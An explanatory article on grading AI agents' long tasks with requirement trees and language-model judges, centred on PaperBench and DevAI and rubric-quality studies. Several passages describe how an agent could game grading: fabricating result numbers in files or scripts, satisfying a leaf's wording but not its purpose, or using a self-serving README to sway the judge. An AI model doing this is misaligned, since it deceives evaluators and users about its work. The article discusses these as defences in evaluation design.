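# Grading AI agents with requirement trees and language-model judges

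## What a requirement tree is and why agent work is graded with one

A requirement tree breaks the grading of a long piece of work into small checks. Its author starts with one broad requirement, for example that an AI system should replicate a research paper, and divides it into narrower ones until each requirement at the bottom is small enough to check on its own. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, then checks the bottom requirements separately, and a formula turns its answers into a score.

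The work being graded usually comes from an agent, a language model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a shell for running commands. The agent's submission is the work it hands in, which may include code, documents, results and any logs from running the code. Its trajectory is the record of its messages, its tool calls and the responses to them. (Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, also calls this a transcript.) Both can be long. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 93 tasks of reproducing published experiments, in fields from antenna design to computational chemistry. The best-scoring agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra, averaged 349 turns and about six hours per task.

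### Why a single mark serves such work badly

Grading is easy when a program can check for success, for example by running tests on a bug fix. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark in which agents replicate machine-learning papers. Their output is complex and unstructured, and the paper says it "cannot be programmatically graded". Two faithful replications of the same paper might share no file name, function or output format, so a script would have nothing fixed to check. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) calls tasks of this kind "non-verifiable". Fixed tests can also be too strict. Anthropic describes an agent that failed an evaluation as written although it had found a better solution for the user. A badly worded requirement in a tree can also penalise a good solution, though the agent usually loses only a fraction of the score.

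Agent work is also very often partly right. In *PAPERBENCHX*, GPT-6-Astra earned 59% of the available credit on average but passed the 90% bar for a full reproduction on only 13 of the 93 tasks. Across all ten agents, 80 of 930 attempts cleared the bar. A pass/fail grade would therefore give zero to more than nine in ten attempts, however close they came to passing. The gap between partial credit and full completion is smaller on web tasks. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 long browsing tasks, such as planning a trip across several booking sites. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, met 68.9% of the requirements on an average task and completed 44.5% of tasks in full.

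Separate requirements also help to locate a failure. Wu and colleagues sort theirs into modelling, execution and validation, and GPT-6-Astra scored 73%, 69% and 53% respectively. So the agent often builds a reasonable model and gets the simulation to run, but falls short when it has to show that the output supports the paper's claim. In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) had already criticised SWE-Bench, a popular test of automated code repair, because it reports only the share of problems an agent resolves and gives developers little idea of what went wrong in the rest.

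Partial credit can make an agent's work look more useful than it is. Of the 304 attempts in *PAPERBENCHX* that scored at least 80% on both modelling and execution, only 53 counted as full reproductions, and a scientist who needs the result may have no use for the other 251. This is a good reason to report the rate of full reproductions alongside the partial-credit score, but a weaker reason to return to a single pass-or-fail mark. The separate verdicts already show whether the agent met every requirement, and they can't be recovered from a single mark.

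Having a language model read everything and give an overall mark causes several problems. A PaperBench submission is often too long for the model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once, so the grader has to pick out the files that matter, and it can only do that sensibly if it knows what it is looking for. Even when the material fits, You, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* that a model which has to weigh many qualities in one pass gives coarse scores that miss specific flaws. Rao and Callison-Burch add the halo effect, familiar from human marking, in which a good impression on one point influences how the others are judged.

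The Odysseys study compared the two approaches. Human annotators marked each requirement as met or not in 120 of Opus 4.6's trajectories. A model that gave each trajectory one overall verdict reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.508 against the human labels (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement). When each requirement was judged separately, kappa was 0.788 on individual requirements and 0.849 on whole tasks, where a task passed only if all its requirements did. The difference is large, but the annotators worked from the same list of requirements, which favours the method that also used it. Some of the gap probably comes from this shared definition of success rather than from closer reading.

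### The parts of a tree and the steps of the job

Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to educational measurement, where a holistic rubric yields one overall grade and an analytic rubric scores each quality separately. Starace and colleagues cite earlier uses of rubrics to grade language models, including the Advanced Reasoning Benchmark of 2023 and BigLaw Bench, which the legal AI company Harvey introduced in 2024.

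A requirement tree is a rubric with levels. One PaperBench tree covers a paper on functional reward encoding, a method in reinforcement learning, which is a form of training by reward. The top level is the reproduction of the paper. The levels below it narrow from implementing the necessary methods to the model, its encoder-decoder network, and the encoder alone. A requirement at the bottom level is that the encoder rescale the reward to a number between 0 and 1 and sort it into one of 32 bins.

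That last requirement is a leaf, which means it isn't split further and the judge decides it directly. The judge is the language model that does the grading, together with its prompt and any tools it has. Its decision on one leaf is a verdict, usually met (1) or not met (0). Each requirement in a PaperBench tree also has a weight, a number that determines how much it counts relative to the others under the same parent. Requirements above the leaves don't need their own verdicts, because Starace and colleagues built the trees so that meeting all of a requirement's children means meeting the requirement itself.

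Grading with such a tree takes four steps:

1. Someone writes the tree. For PaperBench this took several weeks per paper, with help from one of the paper's original authors.
2. The judge gives a verdict on each leaf after looking at the submission, the trajectory or both.
3. A rule combines the verdicts into a score. It may be a plain count or a weighted average, or it may withhold credit for one requirement when the agent has failed another, and the same verdicts can come out as quite different scores.
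4. People grade some of the same work by hand, and the researchers compare their verdicts with the judge's.

The last step exists because people can't do all the grading. An expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt at a PaperBench paper, and a benchmark run produces dozens of attempts.

### PaperBench: replicating research papers

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, consists of 20 papers chosen for Spotlight or Oral presentations at the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning. The agent receives a paper and an addendum that clarifies ambiguities, and must write code from scratch that reproduces the paper's empirical results. It may browse the web but may not use the original authors' code. Starace and colleagues estimate that each paper would take a human expert at least several days. In their main experiments, the agents had up to 12 hours and one graphics processor.

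The submission is a code repository containing a script called `reproduce.sh`. After the agent finishes, the benchmark copies the repository to a fresh machine and runs the script, and the judge looks for results in the output of that run. This makes it harder for an agent to type the paper's numbers into a results file during its own session and pass them off as findings. The agent never sees the tree, so it has to work out from the paper what a replication must contain.

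The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves in total. The smallest has 69 and the largest, for a paper on neural networks that solve physics equations, has 1,963. That paper has almost a quarter of all the leaves but counts for a twentieth of the headline score, which is an average over the 20 papers.

Every leaf belongs to one of three types. A code development leaf concerns whether the source code contains a correct implementation of something, an execution leaf concerns whether the script ran it, and a result match leaf concerns whether the outcome agrees with the paper. Across the 20 papers, there are 3,674 code development leaves, 4,076 execution leaves and 566 result match leaves. Fewer than 7% of the leaves are therefore about matching results, which is the end goal of replication. Starace and colleagues included the other two types so that agents could earn credit for partial progress. This mattered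 a great deal at the time, because the best agent in their main experiment, built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 35.4% on code development but only 0.7% on matching results, and 21.0% overall.

### DevAI: building small AI applications

Zhuge and colleagues, at Meta and King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, published the DevAI benchmark in October 2024 to try out their judge. DevAI's 55 tasks are much smaller, and the agent has 30 minutes for each. Each task begins with a request like one a user might type, usually a paragraph long. For example, a request might be to build a sales forecasting system from a named dataset and save the model, the plots and a report in particular places.

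The requests come with 365 requirements, between six and seven per task on average, and 125 preferences. A requirement is explicit and has a yes-or-no answer, while a preference is softer and optional, for example that a model should capture seasonal trends. The grade doesn't depend on how well the finished model performs, because Zhuge and colleagues thought that agents could too easily overfit to such small and well-studied problems. They wanted to test whether an agent could get through the steps.

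Three open-source agent systems, MetaGPT, GPT-Pilot and OpenHands, attempted all the tasks, each with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the underlying model. Human graders found that GPT-Pilot met 45% of the requirements and OpenHands 43%, counting each requirement on its own. GPT-Pilot and OpenHands each completed one task in full, and MetaGPT completed none.

Task 51 shows what a leaf looks like. The user wants the agent to follow a blog post, *Hidden in Plain Sight*, and produce images with a hidden message in them. The task has three requirements:

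| | Requirement | Prerequisite |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Following the blog post, "set up the script for generating images with hidden text in src/visualize.py" | none |
| R1 | "Ensure the generated images are of 1080p resolution and saved in results/" | R0 |
| R2 | "Create control images embedding the text 'FUTURE' and save them in results/" | R1 |

A judge can settle most of R1 by opening a folder and checking the size of the images. R0 is harder to check because the judge needs some idea of the blog post's instructions. The requirements closely follow the wording of the user's request, including the file paths, so, unlike in PaperBench, an agent that reads the request carefully knows most of what the judge will look for. However, none of the three requirements covers the request's instruction to verify manually that the hidden text is in the images.

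### A tree and a graph

The right-hand column of the table shows the main structural difference between the two benchmarks. A prerequisite is a requirement that the agent must meet before another one can earn credit, and in DevAI prerequisites are the only links between requirements. R1 comes after R0 rather than being part of it, because there are no images to measure until the script exists. A requirement may also have several prerequisites, whereas in a tree each requirement has a single parent. In task 13, which transfers the style of one picture to another, the requirement to record the processing time depends on all five requirements before it.

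Zhuge and colleagues call their requirements "hierarchical", but they also describe them more exactly as a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by arrows that never lead back to where they started. Each task's data file lists the text, category and prerequisites of every requirement, but no weights. Every DevAI requirement is therefore a leaf in the sense used above, because its score doesn't count toward the score of any broader requirement.

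PaperBench's trees, by contrast, record in detail which requirement is part of which and how much each part counts, but very little about what depends on what. Later children of a requirement depend on earlier ones, so matching a result comes after implementing the method, but the tree doesn't specify which earlier requirements a given leaf needs. Starace and colleagues consider this a shortcoming and suggest dependency graphs as a possible remedy.

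## Writing the tree: from a task to requirements that can be checked

Writing the trees took longer than any other part of creating PaperBench. Starace and colleagues contacted 42 authors of suitable papers before 20 had agreed to help. For each paper, two research engineers drafted a tree, and colleagues reviewed it over several rounds. The engineers then shared it with one of the paper's authors, who worked under a formal agreement. The author checked the requirements and answered questions about the methods and results, often over several more rounds. On average, a tree and its accompanying notes took many tens of hours to produce, and the team found it hard to train other people to write trees of the same quality.

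Starace and colleagues also acknowledge that many other trees for the same paper would have been just as valid. A PaperBench score therefore reflects one carefully chosen set of requirements, and another team could have written a different set that led to a different score.

### When a list of requirements is complete

The judge grades only the leaves of a PaperBench tree, so the tree's writer must make sure that meeting all of a requirement's children means meeting the requirement. Suppose the branch for an experiment has leaves for the dataset, the model and the training run, but none for the evaluation. An agent could then earn full credit for the experiment without evaluating anything, and the scores would not show the omission.

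In DevAI, by contrast, Zhuge and colleagues chose requirements that are all necessary for solving the task, but they don't promise that the list is sufficient. An agent can therefore meet every requirement and still leave something out. For example, the requirements for the hidden-message task omit the user's instruction to verify the images. Ideally, a list would be both necessary and sufficient. If it isn't sufficient, an agent can score 100% on unfinished work, and if it contains unnecessary items, an agent can lose credit for something the task never called for.

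In PaperBench, the engineers kept splitting a requirement until they estimated that an expert who already knew the paper could check it in less than 15 minutes. Small leaves give more partial credit and are easier to judge. On average, they take less time than the limit allows. An average tree has about 416 leaves, which would take 104 hours to grade at 15 minutes each, but Starace and colleagues estimate that grading actually takes tens of hours. They expect that trees will need less splitting as judges become more reliable, which would make them less work to write.

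### Three types of leaf in PaperBench

PaperBench's three leaf types are easiest to understand from examples. These come from the tree for a paper on forecasting which examples a language model will forget when someone updates it:

- **Code development:** the agent has written code that generates a model's predictions on the test set of a dataset called P3, grades them by exact match, and uses the outcome to create two further datasets, as the paper describes.
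- **Execution:** the code for evaluating one version of the forecasting method has run on every combination of model, dataset and fine-tuning setup in one of the paper's tables, and has recorded the F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that combines precision and recall).
- **Result match:** the recorded scores show that removing one component of the method, the frequency prior, lowers the average F1 score in every setup.

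The result match leaf is about the direction of an effect, so the judge doesn't have to decide how close a number must be to the one in the paper. But the leaf is strict, and if the effect fails to appear in even one setup, the agent gets no credit for the others.

Besides rewarding partial progress, the mix of types guards against code that only looks right. Fully correct code would run and produce the right results, so code development leaves would be enough if anyone could establish that a large codebase is correct just by reading it, but nobody can. Starace and colleagues also released a cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, which skips the run and grades only the code leaves. The scores of an agent built on OpenAI's o1 model correlated only weakly between the two versions (r = 0.48), so credit for code is a poor substitute for the full grade. The type of a leaf also determines which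 files the judge sees when grading it.

The mix of leaf types varies widely between papers. In the tree for the paper on physics equations, 1,815 of the 1,963 leaves are about execution, probably because the paper repeats similar experiments over many settings. In the forecasting paper's tree, 872 of 921 leaves are about code. The tree for a paper on adapting image-generating models has 71 result match leaves out of 172, more than the other two trees combined. An agent that writes good code but runs few experiments would therefore meet most of the leaves for the forecasting paper and very few for the physics paper, although the effect on its score depends on the weights.

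### Addenda for the agent and the judge

Even a well-written paper leaves some details open, and an agent can lose credit for a reasonable guess if the tree has a leaf about one of them. When an author's answers resolved an ambiguity, the engineers added the clarification to the addendum that comes with the paper. The addendum also states which parts of the paper are out of scope, so that agents don't spend hours on experiments that earn no credit.

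For some papers, Starace and colleagues wrote a second addendum, for the judge alone, with reference information that helps it grade more accurately. Someone writing a tree can use such an addendum to describe a correct implementation, for example, without revealing it to the agent.

### Starting from a user's request or a scientist's standard

DevAI had no source paper, so its requests were written from scratch and the requirements were then derived from them. Anything subjective or unstated went into the preferences, as Task 25 shows. The user asks for a program that recognises emotions in speech, with "robust audio preprocessing (noise removal and normalization)". The requirement covers noise removal and normalization but drops the word "robust", which reappears in a preference that the preprocessing should reduce noise without damaging the speech. The user also asks for a "user-friendly"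 interface, but the requirement is only that people can use it to upload audio files and receive results.

This makes the requirements easier to judge, but it also leaves much of the work's quality ungraded. Two people then reviewed the whole dataset in turn, looking for ambiguous language and inconsistencies between requests and requirements. Zhuge and colleagues report that the reviewers found a "moderate number of errors", even though the tasks are small.

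In open research, there isn't even a finished result to compare with. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents receive a scientific paper and must write a follow-up. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, supplied 15 research directions based on their own papers. The researchers asked them to propose directions that nobody had published and to describe what a successful follow-up would have to achieve. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 then drafted the agent's instructions and two rubrics, one for what the follow-up must establish and one for integrity, such as whether its numbers can be traced to the logs.

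The scientists reviewed these drafts and made 112 edits, or between seven and eight per problem, which is far less work than writing everything from scratch. It's hard to judge the quality of the drafts from this number alone, since a reviewer may make few edits because a draft is sound or because its faults are difficult to spot.

*ICBCBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial research reports, reverses the roles. Financial experts drafted the rubrics, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 refined their structure and clarified the scoring criteria. At least three more experts then reviewed each rubric. In both projects, the experts decided what counted as good work, and the model mainly turned their standards into a usable list.

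### Hiding or disclosing the requirements

PaperBench hides the tree from agents to stop them from tailoring their work to the grading criteria. An agent's score therefore also depends on how well it works out what to replicate. If it skips an experiment because it doesn't realise that the experiment belongs to the paper's main results, it gets no credit for that experiment, even if it could have implemented it perfectly.

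Lee and colleagues instead state every condition of both rubrics in the agent's instructions, so that the difficulty comes from doing the research rather than from guessing hidden information. Hiding the conditions would make little sense for their tasks, because some conditions concern records that no agent could infer from the original paper, such as a plan file with a timestamp from before the evaluation or separate training logs for each random seed. Even with the conditions disclosed, none of the 135 submissions met all of them.

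Whether the agent sees the requirements also changes which mistakes in them are most harmful. If they are hidden, an overly specific leaf is unfair, because the agent can't know that a good alternative will fail. If they are disclosed, the agent can try to comply, but it can also aim for the wording of a leaf while neglecting its purpose. For example, if a leaf only requires an accuracy score in a certain file, an agent can pass it by writing any number there. The integrity rubric in *Into the Unknown* addresses this problem. Hiding a tree is also only a partial defence once the benchmark is public, since later models may have the tree in their training data.

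### How requirements go wrong

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful list of rubric faults called RIFT (Rubric Failure Taxonomy). The list is based on 255 expert annotations of 85 existing rubrics, some written by people and some by models. The experts revised it over four rounds, until further rubrics revealed no new kinds of fault.

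| Fault | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | A word of praise has no concrete standard behind it | A summary must be "clear and sufficiently detailed" |
| Ungrounded verification | The judge has to check a fact without an answer key, source or procedure | The totals of 30 invoices must be correct, but the rubric doesn't give the totals |
| Non-atomic | One requirement contains several claims | A single item requires a summary to be clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging |
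| Missing criteria | No requirement covers part of the task | The user wants an email with a subject line, and the rubric covers only tone, grammar and spelling |
| Rigid | The requirement is narrower than the task | Code that reads a data file must use one particular library |
| Redundant criteria | The same quality counts more than once | "Clear writing" and "clarity of prose" earn separate points |
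| Hackability | Padding is enough for a high score | A recommendation earns full marks for ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not |
| Misaligned | The requirement concerns the wrong goal | A haiku about winter must include academic citations |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Minor points outweigh the main one | A memo earns five points for its filename and one for the right recommendation |

Subjective, ungrounded and non-atomic requirements make graders disagree. The other six faults are harder to notice because graders can agree perfectly on a score that measures the wrong thing.

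Aich and colleagues don't count two requirements as redundant when one must hold before the other can, such as code compiling before it can pass its tests, because each still provides separate information. By that standard, PaperBench is right to have a code leaf, an execution leaf and a result leaf for the same experiment. But the tree on functional reward encoding does contain a real overlap. One leaf requires the implementation to consist of an encoder-decoder network and a policy that uses the encoding, and the next branch covers implementing the encoder-decoder network. The leaf thus contains two claims, and an agent that never builds the network loses credit for it in both places.

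DevAI's speech task has another faulty requirement: "Audio preprocessing, including noise removal and normalization, is implemented in `src/data_loader.py`." An agent that normalizes the audio but doesn't remove noise gets the same zero as an agent that does neither. It's also unclear whether "normalization" refers to the volume of the recordings or to the numbers that the program later extracts from them. And a function that the program never calls would arguably count as "implemented", although the user asked for a project that performs the preprocessing. Four of the other six requirements depend on this one directly or indirectly, so if a requirement counts as met only when its prerequisites are met, an agent that leaves out noise removal fails five of the seven.

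A better version would have three leaves:

1. `src/data_loader.py` contains code that reduces background noise in the recordings, by filtering or any other method.
2. `src/data_loader.py` contains code that brings the recordings to a common volume.
3. The program trains the model on audio that has gone through this preprocessing code.

The phrase "or any other method" keeps the first leaf from depending on one solution. The file path can stay because the user asked for it. The second leaf specifies what normalization means, a choice the tree's author should check with the user, as PaperBench's engineers checked theirs with the papers' authors.

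In a plain list, splitting the preprocessing requirement into three would more than double its weight, from one requirement in seven to three in nine. A tree avoids this because the original requirement can remain as the parent of the three new ones and keep its share of the score.

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) adds that a requirement should make sense without other documents or requirements. PaperBench's leaves often break this rule by referring to a section or table of the paper being replicated. This is harmless in PaperBench because the judge also receives the paper, but a judge that saw only the submission could not use such a leaf.

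Aich and colleagues tested whether a model can proofread a tree before anyone uses it. They inserted known faults into 60 rubrics that experts had written for professional and command-line tasks, then showed Claude Opus 4.8 the faulty and clean rubrics and asked it to name the fault, if any. It was right 56.7% of the time. It recognised only 18% of the clean rubrics as clean, and it missed all 60 cases of ungrounded verification. A statistical classifier identified 75.0% of the inserted faults from measurements such as the number of requirements and their relevance to the task. But the classifier had the advantage of comparing each faulty rubric with its clean original, which isn't possible for a new tree.

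The same study suggests that experts often misjudge the relative importance of requirements. In 10 of the 48 rubrics where a comparison was possible, the weights tended to favour less essential requirements over more essential ones. However, GPT-5.5 judged which requirements were essential by playing a panel of five expert personas, so the result shows that the model and the human experts disagreed but doesn't prove that the experts were wrong.

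### How well models write requirements

When OpenAI built PaperBench, Starace and colleagues found that models such as o1 were excellent at helping people understand and summarise a paper, but struggled to write a reliable tree from start to finish, even after much work on the prompts. Newer models are far more capable, and several studies from 2026 have measured how well these models write requirements.

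*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,147 pairs of answers to users' instructions. For each instruction, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no requirements without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer merged their lists. Seven models then acted as judges and had to pick the answer that people preferred, without requirements, with requirements they had written themselves, and with the human-written ones. The table gives the percentage of correct choices for three of these models.

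| Judge | No requirements | Its own requirements | Human requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

The models were much better at applying good requirements than at writing them. All seven judged more accurately with human requirements than with their own, by 22 to 28 percentage points. Using more samples to write the rubrics didn't help GPT-4o-mini, whose accuracy fell from 48.0% with 4 samples to 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with only two human requirements per instruction, compared with 58.0% with a full set of its own.

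Depending on the method, the generated lists recovered between 26% and 54% of the human requirements, and between 54% and 76% of their items matched no human requirement. Zhang and colleagues call these items hallucinations, which is too harsh, since an item can be sensible even if the annotators didn't think of it. But some of them lead the judge to the wrong verdict. For example, one user wanted Java code that would convert every possible SQL database query into the format of another database, MongoDB. The human requirements included acknowledging that this isn't realistic. The model's requirements specified a particular library and programming pattern, and assumed that the code must cover all cases. Using these, the judge rejected an honest answer that covered a limited set of queries and accepted one that falsely claimed to handle every query.

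The size of the gap partly reflects the choice of examples. Zhang and colleagues looked for difficult pairs, including ones in which the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so judges without requirements often did no better than chance. The gap may well be smaller on ordinary answers. The tasks also called for single responses rather than long pieces of agent work.

In *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?*, Hong, Li and colleagues (2026) generated rubrics for paper reproduction, which is closer to agent work, and compared the resulting scores with those from reference rubrics. Their strongest setup approached the human baseline, a much better result than OpenAI saw in 2025. But the generated rubrics were often too fine-grained, tended to produce high scores and adapted poorly to the paper's field. The study also turned the rubrics into checklists, so it doesn't show whether models can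 build a good hierarchy.

The Rubricon method of Tkachenko and colleagues starts with five draft rubrics and tests them on sample answers from a stronger and a weaker model. For each requirement, it subtracts the weaker model's pass rate from the stronger model's, and it keeps the draft with the largest average difference. It then searches for gaps, partly by having a model write deliberately bad answers that the requirements might miss. Finally, it deletes any requirement that the weaker model passes over 10 percentage points more often than the stronger one, or that an evasive answer could satisfy. On five benchmarks, the resulting rankings of answers agreed with experts' rankings or preferences 9% more than those from the best competing method.

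A requirement selected by its effect on sample answers can separate good answers from bad ones without having much to do with the task. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *From Structure to Validity* that when they chose revised requirements purely by how well they separated answers and how consistently two judges applied them, 17.84% of the chosen requirements weren't valid for the task. Removing invalid candidates before selection solved that problem and gave the best accuracy in choosing between two answers. But the gain was small, with 49.93% accuracy on difficult pairs from RubricBench, against 48.07% for requirements with no refinement. The judges were also fairly old models.

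Qian and colleagues also tested whether generating requirements as a tree helps. The same model wrote both trees and flat lists, and another model checked how many of the experts' requirements each one covered. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the checker, trees covered 57.39% and flat lists 52.17%. Because building a tree takes more model calls, the researchers also generated several flat lists per task, which covered 56.78% on average. This reduced the tree's lead to 0.61 percentage points, and the comparison still favours the tree because the flat lists would probably have covered more if pooled. With Llama 3.1 as the checker, the tree's coverage was only 43.90%, so changing the checker made far more difference than choosing a tree over a list.

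*From Cases to Criteria* (2026) reports closer agreement with expert rubrics from a method that reuses earlier examples and requirements. The case for having experts set the standards is still strong. In *RubricBench*, the method that recovered the most human requirements started from broad criteria written by people, and Zhang and colleagues think this is probably why it did best. Chen and colleagues give another reason for caution. Different models produce quite different rubrics, even though rubrics from the same model are consistent with one another, so the choice of model can affect what an agent has to do to score well.

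Having a model draft the tree saves time only if people can review the draft properly. Starace and colleagues found model-written trees difficult to review and improve because they were so complex. The 15 minutes allowed per leaf are for checking an agent's work against it, and someone also needs time to check that the leaf itself is right.

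## Judging a leaf with a fixed prompt, alone or in groups

SimpleJudge, the judge Starace and colleagues use in PaperBench, treats every leaf the same way. A program gathers files from the submission, puts them into a prompt with the paper and the requirement, and asks a language model for a verdict. Unlike an agent judge, the model has no tools, so it can't open a file that is missing from the prompt.

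The result match leaf about the frequency prior illustrates this process. It requires that removing the prior lowers the average F1 score in every setup. The first step is to run the agent's script, `reproduce.sh`.

### Running the code on a clean machine

Before the rerun, PaperBench deletes files the agent didn't commit to the repository. The rerun produces a log, `reproduce.log`, and whatever result files the script writes. A submission without the script fails all of its execution and result match leaves.

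The judge receives only result files modified after the script started, which excludes scores that the agent typed in earlier. The rerun also exposes code that works only on the agent's machine, for example because the agent installed a package there without adding it to the script.

It doesn't rule out invented results, though. A script can write made-up numbers to a file while it runs, and the file will have a fresh timestamp. The judge can see the numbers if they are in `reproduce.sh` itself, but not if they are in a Python file that the script calls, because it gets no source code when it grades a result match leaf. It might notice the missing experiment when it grades the code leaves, but SimpleJudge grades each leaf independently, so the agent could still keep the credit for the result.

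Starace and colleagues limited the scripts to 12 hours, although the agents' instructions allowed up to seven days. Every script finished in time, and the average one took 5.5 minutes. That is very short for a set of machine-learning experiments, which suggests that most agents ran few experiments or small ones.

The rerun also can't show whether the agent copied the original authors' code, and SimpleJudge's input doesn't include the trajectory. A separate program therefore searches the agents' logs for forbidden web addresses, and a person checks the hits. Starace and colleagues disqualified 10 of 646 runs this way and set their scores to zero.

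### Choosing the files

The type of the leaf determines which files the judge may see:

| | Code development | Execution | Result match |
|---|---|---|---|
| READMEs and other documentation | yes | yes | yes |
| Source code | yes | yes | no |
| `reproduce.sh` | yes | yes | yes |
| `reproduce.log` | no | yes | yes |
| Files written during the rerun | no | no | yes |

This shortens the prompt and keeps the three types of question separate. When the judge decides whether the code is correct, for example, it doesn't see the log, so it can't pass incorrect code because the log looks impressive or fail correct code because the run crashed.

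The selection can leave out relevant files. One execution leaf for the forecasting paper requires that the evaluation has run and that the F1 scores "have been recorded". If the agent's code saves the scores to a file without printing them, the judge has to infer from the code and the log whether they were recorded, because the table excludes output files for execution leaves. For result match leaves, the grading program looks for plain-text files that are likely to contain tables, such as CSV, JSON or HTML files. This excludes graphs saved as images, so an agent that reproduces a figure also needs to save or print the numbers it plots.

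The judge sees the documentation for every type of leaf. The agent's instructions ask for a README that describes what it achieved, how the code relates to the paper and what results to expect. This is a useful guide to a large repository, but it is the agent's own account of its work. Suppose the agent writes in the README that the evaluation covers every setup, but the code skips half of them. On a code leaf the judge can compare the README with the code, but on the frequency prior leaf it can only compare the README with the log and the output. If these contain little detail, a confidently worded README may influence the judge's verdict.

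The program includes all the selected files, each under its filename, if they fit into the model's context with 10,000 tokens to spare (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Otherwise, the model first ranks the files by their relevance to the leaf, using the paper, the addenda, the requirement and a list of file paths, but not the files' contents. For the frequency prior leaf, a file called `f1_without_prior.csv` would probably rank near the top, but a file with the same numbers called `run_07.json` might not.

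The paper is inconsistent about how many of the ranked files the judge receives. According to the main text, it receives the ten highest-ranking files. The appendix also mentions ten files, but then describes a program that adds files in order of rank until the context is full. The ranking prompt has an optional slot for a maximum number of files, so the program could work either way. In a repository with many small files, a limit of ten could leave most of the context empty and still exclude the file that the judge needs. Starace and colleagues released their code, and anyone reproducing the published scores should check this setting there.

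Leaving out a file is particularly harmful because the prompt also tells the judge that it has received all the files and logs, and that it should treat anything missing as a failure by the agent. This rule is sensible for a small submission, as it stops the judge from giving credit for work it can't find. But once the ranking has removed files, the judge no longer has everything, and if it can't find the evaluation code, it will conclude that the agent never wrote it and mark the leaf as not met. A list of the omitted files would at least show the judge that the evidence may be elsewhere.

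### From the prompt to a verdict

The prompt begins with general instructions and the full text of the paper, which the judge must treat as the standard for a correct replication. The addenda follow, including the one that only the judge sees, and then the selected files, the script and the log. The requirement comes near the end, with its type and the question for that type. For the frequency prior leaf, the question is whether the reproduction's outcome agrees with the paper's results.

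Just before the requirement, the judge sees part of the tree for context. According to the main text, the prompt contains the full tree, but according to the appendix, it contains only the leaf's ancestors and the earlier requirements under the same parent. The printed prompt matches the appendix, since it refers to "some of the preceding criteria" and instructs the judge not to grade them. This smaller selection is usually enough to show which experiment or model a leaf refers to. The full tree for the physics paper has 2,551 requirements, counting those above the leaves, and would add a lot of text to every prompt.

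The judge then writes an answer in three parts. It first describes a correct solution and the evidence it will look for. Next it goes through the files, names the ones it relies on and compares them with these expectations. Finally it gives a score of 0 or 1 and explains why. For the frequency prior leaf, the judge might expect a table of F1 scores with and without the prior for every combination of model, dataset and fine-tuning setup. If the output shows that removing the prior raised the score for any combination, the verdict should be 0.

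Writing down the expectations first presumably makes it harder for the judge to lower its standard to fit what the agent did. This protection is incomplete because the submission is already in the prompt when the judge writes its expectations. The written findings also help a person check the verdict. But Rao and Callison-Burch warn that a model's explanation may be a rationalisation, so a convincing explanation doesn't prove that the judge read carefully.

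SimpleJudge has to give a score even when it is uncertain, and any uncertainty it mentions in the explanation doesn't affect that score. Rao and Callison-Burch's *Autorubric* framework lets the judge answer that it can't assess a requirement. The user chooses in advance whether to exclude such requirements from the score, count them as failed or give them partial credit. This option would suit PaperBench well, because a requirement there currently gets the same 0 whether the agent didn't meet it or the relevant file wasn't in the prompt.

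In the last step, a second model, GPT-4o, extracts the score and a short summary of the reasoning from the judge's answer. It also notes whether the answer contained a valid score. The judge can therefore reason in ordinary prose rather than a strict format, but the extraction could introduce errors.

The process repeats for every leaf in the tree. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, the verdicts reached an F1 of 0.83 against human verdicts. The verdicts vary between runs, so the same submission can get different scores.

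### The cost of grading leaf by leaf

SimpleJudge used about 50 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens to grade an average submission in 2025, which cost about $66 with o3-mini. An average tree has about 416 leaves, so each verdict used roughly 120,000 input tokens and 4,800 output tokens, and cost 16 cents. Most of the input is repeated, because the judge receives the paper again for every leaf, usually along with many of the same files.

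Grading one submission cost $8 with GPT-4o mini, $120 with GPT-4o and $830 with o1. Starace and colleagues put the cost of a human expert at $1,200, assuming 12 hours at $100 an hour, but they also estimated that grading a submission takes tens of hours, which would make the cost higher. Running an o1 agent on one paper for 12 hours cost about $400, and grading with o3-mini added about a sixth to that.

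PaperBench Code-Dev, the variant that grades only the code leaves, costs about $10 per submission to grade. It keeps 44% of the leaves but costs only 15% as much to grade as the full PaperBench, probably in part because the judge doesn't have to read logs and results. It also needs no graphics processor, because it skips the rerun.

### One mark for a whole branch

To reduce the repetition, Starace and colleagues tried a simple way of judging several requirements at once. They cut the tree off at a chosen depth and joined the text of everything below each cut into one long requirement. The judge then gave each branch a score between 0 and 1, so a branch could still earn partial credit.

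Starace and colleagues report results for one submission, an attempt to replicate a reinforcement-learning paper whose tree has 361 leaves. They graded it three times at each depth. Merging everything below the third level gave nearly the same total score as grading every leaf, at a tenth of the cost. They call the result preliminary and say the method gave unsatisfactory results in other cases.

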